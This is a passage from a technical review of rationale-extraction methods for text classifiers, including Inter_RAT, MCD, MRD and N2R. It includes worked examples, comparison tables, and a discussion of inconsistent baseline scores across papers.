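Yue and colleagues trace spurious correlations to a confounder, something that influences both the text and the choice of rationale. Their method, Inter_RAT, corrects for it with backdoor adjustment, a standard technique in causal inference. With c for the possible values of the confounder, an ordinary generator follows

P(Z | X) = Σ P(Z | X, c) · P(c | X),

while the adjusted one follows

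P(Z | do(X)) = Σ P(Z | X, c) · P(c).

The notation do(X) means that someone sets the text instead of observing it. In the example of the fatal punch, suppose a generator selects the words about violence with probability 0.9 in a homicide context and 0.3 in a manslaughter context. If the violent text makes homicide seem 90% likely, the ordinary probability of selecting those words is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. If 60% of all cases are homicides, the adjusted probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The adjusted probability is lower because the violent text no longer determines how much weight each context gets.

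The formula requires a known confounder, and Yue and colleagues use the set of labels as a partial substitute. This is reasonable for criminal charges, but for beer the confounder might be the brand's reputation, which a list of smell scores does not capture. Liu and colleagues object that confounders are usually missing from the data and extremely hard to measure. Yue and colleagues also argue that the length limit creates a spurious link between rationale and label, and apply a second adjustment to remove that link. In their experiments on beer reviews with correlated ratings, Inter_RAT had a higher F1 than RNP and INVRAT for all three aspects at all three rationale lengths.

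### MCD and MRD: testing the rationale or the remaining text

In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed the minimum conditional dependence criterion (MCD), which needs neither environments nor a known confounder. It requires that once the rationale is known, the complement provides no further information about the label:

Y ⊥ Zᶜ | Z, or equivalently P(Y|Z) = P(Y|X).

They prove that if the label does not influence any part of the text, this condition holds exactly when the rationale contains all the direct causes of the label. The theorem allows the rationale to contain other text, so only the length limit keeps spurious text out.

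In training, the predictor learns to predict the label from both the full text and the rationale. The generator then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. With perfect predictors, the average of this divergence is

H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X).

The ideal MCD objective ranks rationales in the same order as MMI because H(Y|X) does not depend on the mask. The condition P(Y|Z) = P(Y|X) is the old sufficiency condition. Any improvement over RNP must therefore come from how MCD trains the networks, probably because the predictor also learns from full texts and depends less on the generator's early selections.

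A 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues instead tests the text left after removing the rationale. Under its criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), the generator maximises the divergence between the prediction from the full text and the prediction from the remaining text. If the generator removes a spurious remark, the real reason is still there, so the prediction should not change, just as when it removes irrelevant words.

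Their example of a good brand, where the remarks about smell and taste predict the smell score 90% and 75.6% of the time, shows how the two criteria differ. With perfect predictors, the average divergences in bits are:

| Selected text | MCD (lower is better) | MRD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant words | 0.53 | 0 |
| Remark about taste | 0.33 | 0 |
| Remark about smell | 0 | 0.33 |
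| Both remarks | 0 | 0.53 |

Under MCD, a generator that starts with irrelevant words can improve by moving to the remark about taste. Under MRD, it gains nothing from that move, as Liu and colleagues intended. But once the generator has selected the remark about smell, MRD, unlike MCD, rewards it for adding the one about taste, because that remark is now the best evidence left in the complement. The claim that MRD treats spurious text like noise therefore holds only while the real reason is still in the complement.

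MRD in effect uses the three-player game's comprehensiveness condition as its whole objective, so it inherits that condition's problem with redundancy. If a review praises the smell twice and either remark would be enough to predict the label, removing only one changes little, so the generator gets almost no reward until it has removed both. MRD's predictor also trains only on full texts and complements, so getting predictions with the guarantee of exclusion would require training another predictor on the rationales, as in FRESH.

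MCD beat FR in all nine comparisons on the correlated beer reviews, by up to 13.7 points of F1. It also held up when the generator was skewed to signal the label through the first word. In the hardest version of that test, on palate reviews, MCD's F1 was 63.1%, compared with 51.0% for FR and 8.8% for RNP. MRD had the highest F1 in 17 of 18 comparisons on beer and hotel reviews. Its lead over MCD was 10.4 points for short palate rationales but less than 2.5 points in most other beer comparisons.

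### N2R: measuring what the predictor can use

In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed a non-causal criterion called N2R ("norm to rationale"). It trains the generator to maximise the norm, or length, of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the rationale. The predictor still trains on prediction loss.

The idea comes from research on unfamiliar inputs. The weight matrices of a trained network tend to respond to only some directions in the input space. For example, a matrix that keeps the first of two coordinates and sets the second to zero turns (3, 4) into (3, 0), with norm 3, and (0, 5) into (0, 0), with norm 0, although both inputs have norm 5. N2R assumes that text the network has learned to use produces long vectors and that other text produces short ones.

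This avoids the diminishing returns of MMI. As the share of marked words in a rationale rose, the prediction loss levelled off, but the norm grew increasingly fast. With about 15% of the words selected, N2R had an F1 of 72.7% on appearance and 68.7% on smell, compared with 66.5% and 65.8% for RNP. Combining the norm with the MMI objective raised N2R's scores to 75.2% and 71.3%.

The norm cannot separate reasons from spurious cues, because a planted comma can also produce a long vector if the predictor has learned to use it. Even so, in a comparison using BERT and about 10% of the words, N2R scored 49.9% on appearance and 57.6% on smell, while CR scored 39.0% and 49.1%, according to figures copied from Zhang and colleagues' paper. MRD scored 54.6% and 55.1% in a similar comparison, though its results on appearance varied widely between seeds. A method without a causal argument can therefore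 match human annotations as well as the causal methods.

### One baseline with scores from 20% to 60%

These comparisons are hard to combine because the same method can score very differently in different papers. For appearance, with about 10% of the text selected, RNP has an F1 of 20.0% in Zhang and colleagues' main table, 23.6% in the 2023 paper on MCD and 60.0% in the 2024 paper on MRD. The first figure comes from BERT on short reviews. The other two come from the correlated beer reviews, but the 2023 figure is copied from Yue and colleagues, while the 2024 figure is from a new run.

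The table shows F1 in per cent on those correlated reviews, again with about 10% of the words selected.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP, from Yue and colleagues | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| RNP, new run in 2024 | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| INVRAT | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| Inter_RAT | 54.6 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| MCD | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| MRD | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

On appearance, the new run of RNP reduces MCD's lead from 40 points to 4. Across three aspects and three rationale lengths, the new run beats INVRAT in all nine cases and Inter_RAT in eight. Much of the apparent benefit of causal methods on these reviews therefore came from a weak baseline. INVRAT and Inter_RAT may not be worse than RNP, though, because Liu and colleagues copied the scores for these two causal methods from the earlier paper, and a new run might have improved them too. The new run of RNP was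 also unstable on smell, where its standard deviation over five seeds was 21.7 points.

Liu and colleagues cited the retuned FR results in Zhang and colleagues' paper as evidence that very small changes in training settings can greatly alter scores. They recommended that researchers test their claims on small models until someone understands why large pretrained ones are so sensitive.
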